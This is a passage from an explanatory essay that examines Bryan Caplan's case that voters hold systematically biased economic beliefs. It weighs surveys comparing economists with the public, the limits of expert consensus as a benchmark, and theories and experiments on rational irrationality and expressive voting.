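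In the other five of the eight comparisons, households on average predicted a change in the same direction as the experts did. For example, both groups expected higher oil prices to raise inflation and unemployment.

Only 55% of the experts gave the conventional answer that higher interest rates would both raise unemployment and lower inflation, compared with 11% of households.

Andre and colleagues also studied what people had in mind when they made their predictions, as the economist Stefanie Stantcheva had done earlier for people's judgments of policies such as estate taxes and health insurance. When predicting the effects of a rise in interest rates, households were more likely than experts to think of firms passing on higher borrowing costs to customers, while experts were more likely to think of consumers and firms cutting their spending. Households prompted to think about spending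 predicted lower inflation than those prompted to think about firms' costs.

So the error about interest rates comes at least partly from what people think of first, rather than from a settled belief. That makes it easier to correct, but also easier to spread. A news story that gets everyone thinking about borrowing costs will shift their predictions in the same direction. Personal experience has a similar effect on smaller groups. People who had lived through the 1970s oil crisis predicted larger increases in unemployment and inflation after a rise in oil prices than other people did.

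### Housing and who gets the blame

Surveys found that people's beliefs about housing were unstable but leaned consistently in one direction. *The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) reports three surveys of urban and suburban Americans, in which only a minority thought that a large increase in their region's housing supply would lower prices or rents. An earlier draft, *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024), gave the figure as 30% to 40%.

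Someone choosing blindly between "lower", "higher" and "no change" would be right about a third of the time. People also held these beliefs weakly, and their answers were unstable, which suggests that they had thought little about the subject and were closer to having no opinion than to sharing a wrong one.

The benchmark for housing rests on measured effects of increased supply as well as on what economists say. After Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building across the city, construction boomed and rents ended up an estimated 20% to 30% lower than they would otherwise have been. Studies of Germany and São Paulo also found that extra housing lowered rents, though by much less.

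Few people have experienced such an increase. Elmendorf and his co-authors note in the Journal of Economic Perspectives that the number of American homes grew by only 0.7% a year between 2008 and 2023. The housing people see could easily mislead them, because new homes usually cost more than old ones, and the cities with the most tall buildings, such as New York and San Francisco, are also very expensive. Self-interest seems to be a weaker explanation. There is little evidence that homeowners are less willing than similar renters to support more building across a city or region, even though it could lower the value of their homes.

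The same people understood supply and demand fairly well in other markets. This counts against the broadest version of antimarket bias, because people who rejected supply and demand altogether would have got the other markets wrong too.

They did have stable opinions about who was to blame for high housing prices, and strongly tended to blame developers and landlords. Similarly, most of the public in the 1996 survey blamed oil companies for the price of petrol. In both cases, people leaned most consistently against sellers when asked who or what was responsible for a high price. Antimarket bias may therefore have more to do with how people assign blame than with what they expect to happen when supply changes.

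Blame also influences which policies people want. Elmendorf and colleagues found large majorities in both parties for price controls, housing subsidies, and restrictions on those they blamed. People thought these measures would do more to make housing affordable than allowing more homes to be built. A candidate can therefore count on a large and stable majority for rent control, but would first have to persuade most voters that building more would bring rents down.

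## Whether expert agreement is a valid measure of public error

The 1996 survey showed that economists and the public disagree about the economy. Caplan needs a further argument to conclude that the public is biased, because the economists could be wrong instead, or both groups could be.

### The presumption in favour of experts

Caplan draws on psychology to justify measuring public error against expert agreement. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who pioneered the study of errors in judgment, wrote that researchers demonstrate an error by comparing people's answers with an established fact or an accepted rule of arithmetic, logic or statistics. Caplan argues that experts are the ones who establish these facts and accept these rules. If psychologists can count a departure from what statisticians believe as an error, he sees no reason not to do the same for a departure from what economists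 believe.

But people can check statisticians' rules for themselves. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problems, most people thought that a politically active woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People can't check so quickly whether immigration is holding the economy back.

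Caplan also argues that people already trust experts in fields they can't check, such as science, history and car repair. The book *The Experts Speak* collects hundreds of embarrassing mistakes by experts, and he says it is funny only because experts are usually right. So when an expert and a layperson disagree, the layperson has to give a reason to doubt the expert. Critics of economists gave two reasons, that economists are rich and that they are right-wing. Caplan's regressions found that money and politics explain at most a fifth of the disagreement, and he concludes that the burden of proof is back on the critics. He still thinks the public is sometimes closer to the truth than economists are.

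Ruling out one explanation makes all the remaining ones more likely, including those nobody has tested. Suppose someone starts out 60% confident that economists are right about some issue, with a 20% chance that money or politics has misled them and a 20% chance that something else has. If the survey rules out money and politics completely, confidence in the economists should rise to 75%, and the chance that something else has misled them to 25%. Caplan thinks any such bias would have to be so original that nobody has been smart enough to propose it. Yet he mentions one himself when he says that each generation of economists may have indoctrinated the next. His regressions can't test this because the variable for being an economist captures everything that comes with the job, including knowledge and any indoctrination.

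The comparison with car repair also has a weakness. A mechanic who misdiagnoses a fault usually finds out, because the car still won't start. In *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, Reiss (2019) makes a similar point about pilots, plumbers and surgeons. These professionals agree with their clients on one overriding goal and know how to reach it. Political decisions usually involve several conflicting goals, and experts know much less about how to achieve them.

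### Interests and politics

In a 2006 debate with Caplan, the philosopher David Estlund objected that experts often differ from the public in race, class, gender and religion. Giving more votes to American graduates in the 1930s would have made the electorate even whiter and more male, and Estlund doubts that it would have done better on racial justice. Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *Reply to My Critics* that he had controlled for everything on Estlund's list except religion, which the 1996 survey did not record, and that other research had found little connection between conservative religious beliefs and support for free markets. He added that educated people have long been more tolerant than others, so they would probably have granted equal rights sooner.

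That is a good answer for the characteristics Estlund named, but a regression can control only for characteristics that were measured. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, measured trust in the government and the market, which the 1996 survey had not. They compared a panel of 41 economists at leading American universities with representative samples of about 1,000 households on 19 policy questions. The economists trusted the government and the market much more than the public did, and were also more liberal.

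The share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the share of the public who did by an average of 35 percentage points. When Sapienza and Zingales compared the economists only with Democrats who had at least moderate trust in the market, the gap fell to 30 points. This supports Caplan's finding that politics explains little. But studying economics may lead people to trust markets, or the reverse, so it isn't clear whether a fair comparison should hold trust constant.

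Evidence on ideology within the profession is mixed. Caplan found that differences of opinion among the economists in the 1996 survey were largely random, but that party and ideology were the only characteristics that consistently predicted them. Gordon and Dahl, in *Views among Economists*, studied the same panel as Sapienza and Zingales and found broad agreement, with no sign of separate liberal and conservative camps. The panel was small enough that they could have missed a modest political effect. More importantly, neither study could detect a leaning that nearly all economists share, because both looked for differences among economists.

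The newest general survey of American economists dates from 2020. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez, 2024) compared it with earlier surveys going back four decades and found that agreement had increased on many questions. Economists had become more supportive of using government spending and taxes to manage the economy, and most supported policies to reduce income inequality. One interpretation is Marginal Revolution's *The new consensus of economists is further to the left* (2022).

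These results make it harder to dismiss economists as champions of the free market. But they also show that the benchmark for public error changes over time. Even if the public's opinions had stayed the same for forty years, its measured bias would have changed because economists changed their minds. Some of those changes presumably reflect new evidence and others may reflect new values, but we can't tell which from a survey of economists' conclusions.

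### When the two groups answer different questions

Two people could agree on all of immigration's effects and still disagree about whether it is a "major reason" for the economy's troubles, because one is thinking of total output and the other of low-paid workers. Economists tend to think of total output, but that choice is partly a value judgment.

Reiss illustrates the problem with the economist David Ricardo's example of trade between England and Portugal. If England specialises in cloth and Portugal in wine, they produce more in total, but English winemakers and Portuguese sheep farmers lose their livelihoods. Anyone who calls the arrangement good for both countries assumes that the extra output matters more than those losses. Economists often reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Reiss answers that the losers are rarely compensated in full, and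 that money doesn't replace an occupation.

Reiss goes further and argues that even a statement such as "free trade raises GDP" involves values, since somebody had to decide what GDP should count. This overstates the role of values, because people who dislike GDP as a measure of welfare can still agree on whether a policy raised it. Reiss accepts that a question may have a factual answer once it specifies the country, period, measure and alternative policy. Surveys should therefore ask more specific questions, as the later survey of households' predictions about inflation and unemployment did.

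Caplan tested whether one difference in values, patience, could explain why the public and economists disagree. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had suggested that ordinary people judge capitalism by its short-run effects, while its defenders look further ahead. If so, the two groups might still agree about the facts. The 1996 survey asked whether new technology, foreign competition and downsizing would be good or bad for the country in twenty years. On a scale from 0 (bad) to 2 (good), the public averaged 1.15 and economists in Caplan's data averaged 1.92. Both groups were judging effects twenty years ahead, so impatience can't explain a gap that wide, although they may have had different values in mind when judging what is "good for the country".

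Sapienza and Zingales provide clearer examples of the two groups reading a question differently. The table shows some of their results.

| Statement | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing | Economists uncertain or with no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than standards for cars | 23% | 93% | 5% |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 46% | 92% | 3% |
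| The benefits of the 2009 stimulus will exceed its costs | 43% | 53% | 33% |
| Chief executives are overpaid | 67% | 39% | 52% |
| School vouchers would make most students better off | 56% | 51% | 43% |

The public gave nearly the same answer to both statements about the stimulus, a package of about $800 billion in spending and tax cuts, while economists answered the two very differently. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists took the first statement literally, in which case one extra job would make it true, while the public treated both as asking whether the stimulus had been worthwhile. If so, the 46-point gap on unemployment is a poor measure of what the public got wrong.

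The carbon tax produced the widest gap, but ignorance of economics doesn't seem to explain it. Seventy per cent of the public knew that stricter standards would make cars more expensive. Only 17% of supporters of standards said they would switch to a tax if the government promised to cut their other taxes in return. Of those who said they wouldn't, 51% did not trust the government to keep its promise. An economist who assumes the money will come back and a driver who assumes it won't can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Whether governments keep such promises is an empirical question, and economists have no special claim to know the answer.

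The table also shows that a gap can be wide because economists don't know the answer. Half of them had no view on whether chief executives were overpaid. The public may have been overconfident in answering, but economists' uncertainty doesn't show that the public was wrong.

### Do trade agreements cost American jobs?

Free trade ought to be the best case for using economists as a benchmark. Noahpinion (2013) calls it the one issue on which American economists famously agree. In a survey by Robert Whaples, summarised by the Cato Institute, 83% of economists wanted the United States to remove its remaining tariffs and other trade barriers, and 10% did not.

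The 1996 survey asked more specifically whether trade agreements had created American jobs, cost American jobs or made little difference. Caplan scored these answers as 2, 0 and 1. The public averaged 0.64, so people who thought the agreements had cost jobs outnumbered those who thought they had created jobs by 36 percentage points. Economists averaged 1.46, which means the opposite view led by 46 points among them. Caplan's model predicts that someone with the public's typical income, politics and education would score 0.55 as a non-economist and 1.08 as an economist, so about two-thirds of the gap remains after adjusting for those characteristics.

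Standard trade theory predicts that trade agreements change which jobs people do, as workers move from industries that compete with imports to ones that pay better. It doesn't imply that the agreements create jobs overall. Over the long run, the total number of jobs depends much more on other things, such as the size of the workforce. By that reasoning, the best answer was "little difference".

Later research made the question harder. Chinese exports to the United States grew rapidly in the 1990s, and even faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *The China Syndrome*, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013), divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose factories made the same goods as China with those whose factories didn't. Imports might have risen because of changes in the American economy, so the paper used the growth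 of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise that came from China.

Places that faced more Chinese competition lost more manufacturing jobs, and more of their residents were unemployed or had stopped looking for work. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. They and two colleagues later estimated that it eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011, including those at suppliers and other affected businesses. Employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed more than a decade later, although many economists had expected displaced workers to move to other places or industries fairly quickly.

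Comparing places in this way measures local losses well but can't by itself give a national total. Suppose employment in a furniture town falls by 4 percentage points relative to a town with no furniture factories. The furniture town may have lost 4 points while the other was unaffected, or it may have lost 2 while the other gained 2 because cheaper materials and growing exports helped its employers. The comparison gives the same result in both cases, but the national effect is a loss in the first and roughly zero in the second.

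Critics have focused on these missing gains. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found that growth in American exports worldwide created enough jobs between 1991 and 2007 to offset most of the losses from Chinese imports. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro built a model of the whole economy in which Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs but left the country better off overall, with large differences between places. Their result depends on assumptions about how easily people move and change jobs. Comparing places requires fewer assumptions but shows only how some places fared relative to others.

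None of this directly tests the answers people gave in 1996, when the best-known agreement was the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with Canada and Mexico. But if "little difference" was the best answer about the national total, economists missed it by 0.46 points and the public by 0.36 in the opposite direction. Using economists as the benchmark would then make the public's error look more than twice as large as it was. Economists do better on Caplan's adjusted figures, since 1.08 is almost exactly "little difference". The public was right that import competition could do serious damage, though that doesn't make it right about the country as a whole.

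Some people may also have judged NAFTA by its effect on them rather than its total effect. Sapienza and Zingales found that 95% of economists but only 46% of the public thought it had made Americans better off on average. Of those who thought it had made the average citizen worse off, 20% explained that they were personally worse off. Suppose a trade agreement costs 60 people $100 each and gives 40 people $400 each. The average gain is $100, but if everyone answered from personal experience, 60% would say the agreement had done harm, while economists would correctly say it had done good on average. Sapienza and Zingales found no sign that this misunderstanding explains the gaps across all 19 questions, but it could explain part of the gap on NAFTA.

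### Mistakes that experts share

An expert consensus can weaken when better evidence arrives, as it did on the minimum wage. In 1978, 90% of surveyed members of the American Economic Association agreed that minimum wages substantially reduce employment, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by FEE, a free-market foundation. In the 1990s, David Card and Alan Krueger studied what happened when New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. They found no loss of jobs in New Jersey, and possibly a gain. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, says the consensus first weakened seriously with their work.

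Economists have since disagreed about whether minimum wages reduce employment. Reiss quotes Paul Krugman, who had expected a clear loss of jobs but now sees no evidence of one when the minimum wage starts as low as it is in America. Reiss also quotes a 2008 review by David Neumark and William Wascher, which concluded that most studies do find fewer opportunities for low-skilled workers. Anyone who used economists as the benchmark in 1978 would have counted the belief that minimum wages eliminate few jobs as a plain error, but by the 2000s many economists held it.

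A defender of economists can fairly reply that they changed their minds when the data changed, as experts should. That is a reason to trust the profession in the long run, but less of a reason to judge the public's beliefs against the consensus of a particular year, especially if that consensus rests more on theory than on measurement.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts more broadly. Over two decades, he collected about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts and checked them against what happened. According to Cato Unbound, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple formula that predicted more of the same. Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

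Caplan admires Tetlock's work, but on the blog Econlib (2005) he argues that it doesn't undermine his own because Tetlock left out the questions experts have already settled, which they would consider dumb. In his view, experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but the study shows nothing about their core findings. He later wrote on Econlib (2007) that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". In a comment on the first post, his colleague Robin Hanson called Caplan's argument a fine hypothesis and hoped that somebody would test it.

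The political philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Reiss criticises, makes the same defence and adds that Tetlock's non-experts were Berkeley students, who aren't typical of the public. Reiss replies that using students makes the comparison more useful because they were about as intelligent as the experts and had a good general education. The comparison therefore isolates the value of specialist knowledge, which turned out to be small. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to rely on specialists for forecasts, but it doesn't show that the general public would have done as well.

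Caplan's distinction between settled and unsettled questions is sensible, but it limits what he can conclude from the 1996 survey. Its designers chose questions that had attracted attention from the public and the media, as Caplan notes, rather than ones that economists considered settled. Economists were nearly unanimous on some of the 37 questions, such as whether technology benefits the economy. Others, such as forecasts of living standards over the next five years, look more like Tetlock's questions. If experts' forecasts deserve less trust than their core findings, a disagreement between economists and the public about living standards is weaker evidence of public error than one about technology.

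### Why economists agree

Agreement is good evidence when people reach it independently. Reiss argues that economists often don't, and gives reasons why a profession might agree on something false. Nearly all economists at leading universities learned the same mainstream theory, and they may share a narrow view of what counts as evidence. People may also choose a field because they already hold its typical beliefs or values. A survey of mainstream economists will make agreement look more complete than it is, because critics of free trade work largely outside the mainstream. One of them, Ha-Joon Chang, points out that Britain and the United States grew rich behind protective barriers.

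If shared training gave economists' errors a correlation of 0.25, the average answer of the 250 economists in the 1996 survey would be no more reliable than that of four economists whose errors were independent. The same limit applies to any group of experts who learned from the same textbooks, including those who judge AI systems' answers. Nobody knows the correlation for economists, and measuring it would require knowing how often they are wrong.

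Some indirect evidence suggests that economists agree more on questions they have researched more. Gordon and Dahl found that the panel agreed most on questions that economists had studied extensively. Sapienza and Zingales found that the public differed most from economists on the questions where the fewest economists were uncertain. The gap was about 4 points wider for every 10-point drop in the share of economists who were uncertain, although the estimate was only weakly significant. This is what we would expect if economists learn things that the public doesn't know. But Sapienza and Zingales point out that the panel's members, who answered under their own names, may have felt pressure to match the published literature. That pressure would be strongest on the questions with the most published research.

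Telling people what economists think did little to bring their views closer to the experts'. When interviewers said that nearly all experts considered a carbon tax better, support for it rose only from 23% to 26%. Similar information raised the share who thought NAFTA had been good for Americans from 46% to 51%. When people were told that experts consider stock prices hard to predict, the share who agreed fell from 55% to 42%. Sapienza and Zingales conclude that ignorance doesn't explain the gap between economists and the public. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that people don't defer to economists. Participants heard that experts agree but not why, so someone who didn't know the argument for a carbon tax would still not know it.

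Caplan's better answer to the charge that economists merely indoctrinate each other is that education in general moves people towards economists' views. General education and training in economics moved answers in the same direction on 19 of the 37 questions, and in opposite directions on only two. Going from the lowest level of education to the highest had more than half the effect of a doctorate in economics. Other researchers found that educated people also think more like toxicologists about chemical risks. Most educated people never trained as economists, so graduate school can't fully explain why they agree with economists. But many of them will have taken an economics course or read writers who had, so their agreement is not fully independent.

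The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman accepts that the public makes economic mistakes but disputes that they are obvious. In *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* (2008), Bennett and Friedman argue that people's mistakes about economics come from ignorance they did not choose. In the debate with Caplan, Friedman pointed out that economists' conclusions are counterintuitive, which is why the world needed Adam Smith to work them out.

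This affects the benchmark as well as the diagnosis. Caplan encourages doubters to read a basic textbook and then look at the public's answers, many of which he finds silly. A whole profession would be unlikely to miss truths that plain, but if economics is difficult, as Friedman says, sincere and intelligent economists can get it wrong too. In Cato Unbound's *Truth Isn't Self-Evident; Mistake Isn't Deliberate* (2006), Friedman draws a comparison with religion. Believers have every reason to get religion right if their salvation depends on it, yet religions contradict one another, so most believers must be wrong. The comparison shows that sincerity and strong motives don't guarantee the truth, though it leaves out the data that economists can use to correct themselves.

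### Other ways to measure error

Facts that anyone can look up avoid most of these problems. In *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*, Gibbons (2021) answers Reiss by pointing out that much politically relevant knowledge has nothing to do with social science, such as who holds office, what the candidates propose and how the government spends its budget. Experts don't disagree about these facts, and voters who get them wrong can blame the wrong politician or vote for a policy they don't want. The public's error about foreign aid concerns a fact of this kind, so people can recognise it without trusting economists.

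But such facts rarely settle a dispute about policy, and numerical answers have to be interpreted carefully. Caplan reports that the public's average guess for the typical company's rate of profit was close to 50%, which he treats as a wild overestimate. The guess is far too high, but people who picked a number between 0 and 100 at random would also average 50%, so the figure doesn't show that the public had a low opinion of business. The correct rate also wouldn't establish whether profits are "too high".

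Comparing forecasts with what later happened tests experts and the public by the same standard. In 1996, the survey asked whether the average American's standard of living would rise, stay the same or fall over the next five years. On a scale from 0 (fall) to 2 (rise), economists averaged 1.43 and the public 0.93. American incomes grew strongly in the late 1990s, so economists were closer. One forecast made just before a boom is weak evidence of skill, but enough forecasts, collected as Tetlock did, can show who is more accurate without assuming it in advance.

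Outcomes are less useful for judging policies, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the country otherwise. The best substitute is to compare places that adopted a policy with similar places that did not, as with New Jersey's minimum wage and Auckland's housing reform. These comparisons can overturn a consensus, but there are far fewer of them than policies to judge. It is also hard to estimate a policy's national effect from them, as it is with the research on Chinese imports.

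The remaining option is to compare well-informed members of the public with people who know less. In his reply on Cato Unbound, Caplan cites Althaus's finding that better-informed people at every income level were more supportive of free-market policies. These people are not economists, so economists' salaries and graduate training can't explain their views. The finding supports Caplan on the general direction of the public's error. It doesn't show how large the error is on any particular question because, as Gilens found, people who do well on political quizzes may still lack the facts relevant to a specific policy.

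## Why shared errors persist: cheap false beliefs and expressive voting

Ignorance alone gives people no reason to err in the same direction. Someone who knows nothing about tariffs is as likely to underrate them as to overrate them. Caplan gives an example from economic theory in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*. Used-car buyers can't tell whether a particular car is any good, but they know what used cars are worth on average, so their mistakes are random. Rational ignorance can explain why voters know so little about trade, but not why most of them would make the same mistake about it for generations.

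This argument fails when the same thing misleads many ignorant people, as often happens. For example, people who think Los Angeles is west of Reno are all misled by the same fact, that California is on the coast. A shared error lasts only if many people share its cause, which could be a wish, a habit of thought or a source of information.

Caplan thinks shared errors persist mainly because people want to believe them. In the essay that opened his 2006 debate on Cato Unbound, he argues that people who were merely ignorant about immigration would have no firm opinion on it. Yet many are certain that it does harm, and get angry with anyone who disagrees. Caplan concludes that some beliefs feel better than others, and that blaming foreigners for the country's troubles feels better than blaming ourselves. The certainty is hard to explain by rational ignorance alone. The anger is weaker evidence,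 because it may come from a disagreement about values. Someone who hears an economist praise layoffs, for example, may be angry at what sounds like callousness.

### The demand for false beliefs

Caplan's theory of rational irrationality treats comforting false beliefs as a good that people buy. The quantity is how far a person's belief departs from what an unbiased look at the evidence would support, and the price is the material loss the person can expect from acting on it. As with other goods, people want less when the price rises. Surgeons might enjoy believing that they operate well when drunk, but acting on that belief would end their careers. They lose almost nothing by holding a mistaken belief about tariffs, because their votes are very unlikely to change trade policy.

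For a voter, the price is

price of a false belief = p × D

where D is what the voter loses if the worse policy wins, and p is the chance that one vote decides the result.

Suppose Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, holds a mistaken belief that gives him $10 worth of pride but leads to a decision that costs him $1,000. He bears the whole cost, so he has good reason to give the belief up. Now suppose he shares the island with many other people, they decide by majority vote, and he has a 0.1% chance of casting the deciding vote. The expected cost of his belief falls to 0.001 × $1,000, or $1, so he is better off keeping it. Everyone else faces the same expected cost. If most of them enjoy the same belief and vote accordingly, everyone loses $1,000, including those who voted the other way. The expected cost falls further as the mistake spreads, because one vote is less likely to decide a lopsided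 election.

Caplan uses similar figures for a tariff that costs each voter $1,000, when believing in the tariff is worth $10 to each voter. All of them will vote for it as long as each one's chance of deciding the outcome is below 1%, and each ends up $990 worse off. He compares this to air pollution, where drivers hardly notice the fumes from their own cars but breathe the fumes from a million others.

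In large elections p is much smaller than 0.1%. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, cite an estimate that a single vote had on average a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. At those odds, a mistaken vote that would cost the voter $1,000 if it decided the election has an expected cost of less than a hundredth of a cent.

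The theory holds even if people have only a weak taste for false beliefs. Caplan describes someone who would give up a false belief if holding it did them even slight harm. This person would be sensible at work and in the shops, but would still vote for whatever felt best, because voting on a false belief does them practically no harm.

However, the demand curve doesn't determine which way people's errors lean. If half the voters enjoyed believing that trade ruins the country and the other half that it makes everyone rich, each voter would risk just as little by being wrong, but their errors would largely cancel out. Caplan therefore needs most people to enjoy the same belief. His evidence that people have feelings about beliefs comes largely from introspection and from memoirs, such as Whittaker Chambers's description of leaving Communism as agony. That shows how much a belief can matter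 to someone, but not that most Americans enjoy distrusting imports.

The price of a false belief could also be much higher if, as Caplan holds, people vote for what they think is good for the country. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *Economics and voter irrationality* that people who care about others also lose something when a bad policy hurts others. If a policy costs 300 million Americans $1,000 each, the total harm is $300 billion, and a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of bringing it about carries an expected loss of $5,000. Even a voter who cared a thousandth as much about a stranger as about themselves would face a price of about $5.

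Caplan argues that people don't act as if their votes mattered much. Poll taxes, which people had to pay to vote, reduced turnout significantly. But many people also avoid small parties to avoid wasting their vote, which makes sense only if they think it might count. And if voters have never worked out what a vote is worth, it is less clear that they are responding to how little their mistakes harm them.

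### Can people choose what to believe?

Nobody can decide to believe something they know to be false, a point Friedman used against Caplan in their debate. In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), he recalls a conference of economists who were convinced that foreign aid does harm and wondered why rich countries kept giving it. One suggestion was that supporting aid makes people feel good even though they know it fails. Friedman thinks voters who get economics wrong have usually either never come across it or found it too difficult, so they have no need to deceive themselves.

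Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *Why Not Irrationality* (2006) with the example of someone who readily accepts conclusions he would like to be true and is sceptical of those he would not. This person never believes anything he knows to be false, but he protects his favourite beliefs by not examining them. In his book, Caplan argues that people believe whatever feels best until they notice that a mistake could harm them, and then they think harder. He calls this "standby" rationality.

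His most striking example is Stalin. Marxist philosophers objected to both genetics and modern physics. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their jobs. Physicists faced a similar attack until Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, warned that giving up relativity and quantum mechanics would mean giving up the bomb. The authorities then cancelled a conference intended to begin the purge. Stalin badly wanted the bomb, but bad harvests were no great threat to him. The story fits the theory, but the physicists' argument was also unusually clear. Even a leader with no fondness for Marxist biology might have found it easier to follow than a dispute about plant breeding.

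Caplan's example from his own teaching is less convincing. Students get angry when he says that pushing wages up increases unemployment, but when they apply for jobs they don't ask for a million dollars a year. To ask for a realistic salary, they need only a rough idea of what employers pay. They could have that and still sincerely doubt that a minimum wage destroys jobs, as many economists now do.

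Paulson (2024), in *The very idea of rational irrationality*, argues that the theory fails even if nobody consciously chooses a false belief. Paulson builds on a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill. You don't have to drink it to get the money. But you know that by tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Paulson thinks believing a policy is best similarly commits you to wanting it enacted, and that the comfort you get from the belief is no reason to want the policy, however unlikely your vote is to decide the election.

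If Paulson is right, voters who hold comforting false beliefs are making a mistake, and Caplan should not call it rational. Voters might still make this mistake more often when it harms them less. Only that part of Caplan's theory matters for whether errors cancel.

### Voting as cheering

Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's theory of expressive voting can explain why people vote for harmful policies even when they hold no false beliefs. *Democracy and Decision* (1993) compares voters to football fans, who cheer to show their loyalty and don't expect to change the score. Expressive voters similarly vote for the satisfaction of taking a patriotic or compassionate position.

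In 1971, the economist Gordon Tullock described how cheap expressive voting can be. Suppose someone would rather keep $100 than give it to charity, but would enjoy voting for a $100 tax on everyone to fund the same charity. If their vote has a 0.1% chance of deciding the result, its expected cost to them is 10 cents. A majority could therefore impose a donation that none of its members would have made alone.

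Expressive voting and rational irrationality both depend on the fact that a single vote is very unlikely to change the result, but they differ in what voters believe. Expressive voters may know that a tariff will make the country poorer and still vote for it because they enjoy showing their patriotism. Rationally irrational voters think the tariff will make the country richer, and they would no longer enjoy supporting it if they were convinced otherwise.

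Caplan accepts that some people vote expressively but thinks false beliefs are more common, because few supporters of a harmful policy admit that it is harmful. In one of Brennan and Lomasky's examples, voters choose a ruinous war for the sake of honour, though none of them would choose it if the decision were theirs alone. Caplan replies that people who call for war usually expect to win it. The 1996 survey supports him to some extent, since its questions were about what people believed about the economy, and expressive voters who knew the truth could have given the same answers as economists. But a survey answer, like a single vote, has little consequence for the person who gives it, so people could have been answering expressively too.

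Some voters seem to fit the expressive theory. Tyran and Wagner mention British voters who voted to leave the European Union out of patriotism or protest, and later said they would have voted to remain if they had known leaving could win. But people may say this to excuse a choice they regret. A French study that Tyran and Wagner cite offers firmer evidence that people vote for reasons other than changing the result. Some overseas territories were still voting in presidential elections after exit polls from the mainland were public. This reduced turnout there by about 11%, but many people voted anyway. The study doesn't show whether their reasons for voting affected which candidate they chose.

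### Does a cheaper vote change the choice?

Most laboratory tests of expressive voting have people choose between keeping money and doing something generous with it. If the expected cost of a generous vote affects how people vote, they should vote more generously when they are less likely to decide the result.

*Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (Tyran 2002, published in a journal in 2004) tested whether people vote more generously when their vote is unlikely to matter, and found that they don't. In classroom experiments, 220 participants each received about $10 and voted on whether everyone should give the money to charity. Tyran varied the share of yes votes needed from 1% to 99% and asked people how many of the others they expected to approve. Expressive voting predicts that people who expect a result far from the threshold will be the most willing to vote yes, because they have little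 chance of deciding it. But people voted yes more often the more support they expected from others, as if they wanted to be on the winning side. Such bandwagon voting can produce shared errors, because people who follow the expected majority don't make independent mistakes.

*Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) reports an experiment with 104 participants that supports the theory's prediction. Voters earned more from one option, while the other was fairer to the group and produced more money in total. The researchers carried out the choice of one randomly selected voter, so voters could know their exact chance of deciding, which ranged from 9% to 100%. Voting cost a little, and people could abstain. Those who voted were more likely to choose the fairer option when their chance of deciding was lower, although overall fewer than half of them chose it.

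Other researchers have not reliably found the same effect. Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad gave 459 people $5, $10 or $15 each and had them choose, in groups of nine, whether to equalise the amounts. About half the choices were for equality, and the chance that a person's choice would decide the outcome made no difference under either majority voting or a random draw. In an earlier experiment, John Carter and Stephen Guerette found weak support for the theory, but that support disappeared when they changed the settings.

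Moses Shayo and Alon Harel tested much lower odds of casting the deciding vote. Groups of six voted on how to divide $50 among four of their members. Among members with money at stake, 29% voted for an equal division when their vote had a 24% chance of deciding the outcome, and 40% did when it had a 0.01% chance. The difference was only weakly significant. Even if it is real, people were not very sensitive to the expected cost of voting for equality, since that cost fell by a factor of 2,400 while support rose by 11 percentage points.

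Tyran and Wagner review experiments on the theory and count two that clearly support it, three that support it weakly and four that do not support it. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin varied the size of the electorate in *Expressive voting and political ideology in a laboratory democracy* (2017) and also found mixed results. One possible reason is that picking a voter at random makes that person wholly responsible for the outcome, whereas in a real election people can feel that nobody in particular is responsible.

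None of these experiments provides much evidence about rational irrationality, because participants knew what each option would do and so had no false beliefs to indulge.

### Paying people to be right

Factual questions are a better test of Caplan's theory. Robbett and Matthews (2018), in *Partisan bias and expressive voting*, had people answer politically charged factual questions either alone or by group vote. People's answers favoured their own party more when they voted as a group, as both theories predict.

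In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the two groups usually answer differently. Paying them small amounts for correct answers, and for admitting they didn't know, sharply narrowed the gap between them. The same year, Markus Prior and colleagues found that paying for accuracy also reduced party bias in answers about the economy.

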